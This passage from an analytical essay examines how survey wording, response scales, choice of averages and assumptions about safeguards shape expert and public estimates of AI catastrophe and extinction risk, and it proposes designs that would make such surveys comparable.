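The two figures differ by nearly six orders of magnitude. Examples like the newborn president may pull answers down, just as a percentage scale may pull them up because most people think in whole numbers, so the lower figure shouldn't be treated as the public's real opinion. Karger and colleagues also introduced the rare examples and switched to odds at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each change lowered the answers. Two more groups would help separate the effects. One would see rare examples written as percentages, and the other would write odds after seeing only everyday examples.

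AI's share of the risk changed much less than the estimates themselves. Dividing the median for AI by the median for all causes gives 40% in the first survey (2% ÷ 5%) and 50% in the second. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to individual opinions, but these results suggest that people can have a fairly stable view of which danger is bigger even when their estimates of each danger's size are very unstable. Surveys that ask for shares may therefore get more stable answers than surveys that ask for probabilities.

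Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on AI experts. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents might show a similar effect, but think that expertise and quantitative training could reduce it. They add that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, which suggests to them that more examples of risks would not radically lower the estimates. That argument is weak, since worry may have prompted those researchers to think about the risk. A better argument is that many specialists had a number in mind before anyone asked. Superforecasters also have practice with small probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, their median for extinction through AI by 2030 was one in a million, so a percentage scale evidently didn't stop them from giving very low estimates.

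AI researchers' forecasts about timing depend on the question's format. In the 2023 survey, a random half of those asked about timing gave the probability that machines would outperform people at every task by certain years. The rest gave the years by which that would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first group's combined answers and 17 years away in the second's. The "inability to control" wording also affected AI researchers' extinction estimates, but by much less.

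The format of the question would matter even if it affected experts much less than it affected the public. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the tournament's AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If a change of format lowered only the experts' estimates, by a factor of ten, their median would be 0.3%, below that of the superforecasters. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events and that the numbers may be too high or too low. Karger still thinks it is important to record and compare them.

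### When the larger disaster gets the higher probability

A larger disaster can't be more likely than a smaller one that includes it. Yet two recent panels gave figures that seem to break this rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. Assuming that such an event happens, experts gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. The probability of one by 2031 is therefore about:

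0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 15%

The same calculation for superforecasters gives about 17%. These are products of medians, so they are approximate.

| Event | Who estimated it | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, from any use or failure of AI | Forecasting panel | 2031 | About 15% |
| Over a million deaths, over $100 billion of losses, or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities alone | Delphi panel | 2030 | 21.5% |
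| Over 10% of humanity dies, from any AI cause | Forecasting panel | 2030 | 0.3% |

The Delphi panel gave a higher probability than the forecasting panel, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher and its estimate covered only one of 24 risk categories. The two panels' monetary thresholds were about the same.

Intangible harm could explain part of this. MIT FutureTech's version of the Delphi scale counts a total surveillance state, a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust, and the lasting entrenchment of authoritarian rule as catastrophic. None of these has to involve 50 deaths or a measurable loss, so the forecasting panel may have left them out. To explain the whole gap, such outcomes would have to account for at least six of the 21.5 points. That seems a lot for five years, especially since some of the scale's other catastrophes, such as power failures across several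 countries, would probably cost over $100 billion anyway.

The two panels may also have counted financial losses differently. The forecasters had to imagine an event, while the Delphi panellists could add up losses over five years. Assuming slow AI progress, the forecasting panel's median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If losses rise steadily between those years, they come to about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. If AI were responsible for 60% of that, the losses it caused would pass the $100 billion threshold through ordinary online crime in one country, even if no single event was large enough to make the news.

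Some of the difference may come from who was surveyed, since the Delphi panellists rated only their own specialisms. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

The choice of average could matter even more. The Delphi figures are means, while the forecasting panel's are medians. The mean of the AI authors' 2023 extinction estimates was over three times the median, and the Delphi answers on dangerous capabilities seem to have been about as widely spread. If they were similarly skewed, the median Delphi specialist may have given well under 15%, and much of the apparent conflict would disappear.

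In estimating 21.5%, the Delphi panel also assumed that nobody would add new safeguards. The forecasters made no such assumption in this question, so they could allow for whatever governments and companies might do. When the panel assumed pragmatic safeguards, its estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. An estimate that allowed for both possibilities would fall between 12% and 21.5%.

Partition dependence could have raised the Delphi figures too. Panellists spread 100 points over five levels of harm, so an even split gives "catastrophic" 20 points. A panellist who thought a catastrophe impossible but gave the even split a weight of 30% would still assign "catastrophic" 6 points. That might help explain why all 24 risks, including toxic content and unequal performance across groups, had more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with safeguards. The forecasting panel's question about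 a tenth of humanity dying had only two outcomes, so an even split would be 50%. The median expert's answer was 0.3%, which can hardly have been pulled towards 50%. A five-level scale may influence answers more than a yes-or-no question does, or the forecasters may be better at resisting the pull.

The wording of the Delphi question could have had the opposite effect. Panellists answered "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a risk by dividing 100 points among the levels. But a risk can cause both thousands of minor harms and one catastrophe in the same five years. A panellist who treated the points as shares of all incidents would have put nearly all of them on the lower levels, even if they thought one catastrophe was likely.

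Saeri and colleagues caution that their results are hard to compare with those of forecasting tournaments, but they describe their panel's judgements as broadly consistent with estimates from forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. This is a loose standard, since 2.5% and 21.5% would meet it, and the difference between them is large for someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

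### Making two surveys comparable

To get comparable results, two survey teams would first have to agree on which event to ask about. They could ask about deaths, financial losses and political harms in separate questions, set the same deadline, and say whether losses must come from a single incident or may accumulate. They would also have to tell respondents whether to assume that present policies continue.

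Existential catastrophe is harder to define exactly. In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, Clarke gives "at least 10% reduction in the value of the future" as an example of a more precise phrase. But Clarke doubts that more precise wording would have fixed the 2020 survey, because many of its concepts had no definition that most respondents would have accepted.

To rank scenarios, organisers could ask each person for the total probability of catastrophe and each scenario's share of it, then publish the products. The options should be mutually exclusive, which several of the Delphi categories were not. One way to achieve this is for respondents to first divide the probability between catastrophes that misaligned AI causes, catastrophes that people cause with AI, and everything else, and then divide each part further. Adding a third misalignment scenario would then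 not take probability away from war.

Random assignment would show how much the list matters. Half the respondents could see one misalignment option and the other half three. Suppose individual totals for misalignment have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a 7.5-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 7.5² ≈ 174 people per version

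The 2020 survey, with 75 respondents, was much too small for this, but a survey the size of AI Impacts' would easily be large enough. The same approach would work for percentages and odds, and would finally test how example odds affect experts' answers. If researchers published the median, mean and quartiles for every question, readers would not have to guess how lopsided the answers were.

An open question before the list would reveal scenarios the organisers had missed. However, a commenter on Clarke's post who works on surveys at the research organisation Rethink Priorities warns that writing answers takes effort, and that tired or annoyed respondents may rush the remaining questions or give up. Those who give up may also differ from those who finish. The commenter suggests considering separate studies, starting with interviews or written answers and following with a larger survey.

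Repeating even one question word for word in every survey would show how much of the difference in answers comes from the people surveyed. The organisers of the 2026 Harvard event came close by asking a version of AI Impacts' extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median answer after the event was 70%, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. Much of that gap must come from who attended and what they had just heard, but some may come from the wording, because the Harvard question concerned "unimpeded AI development".
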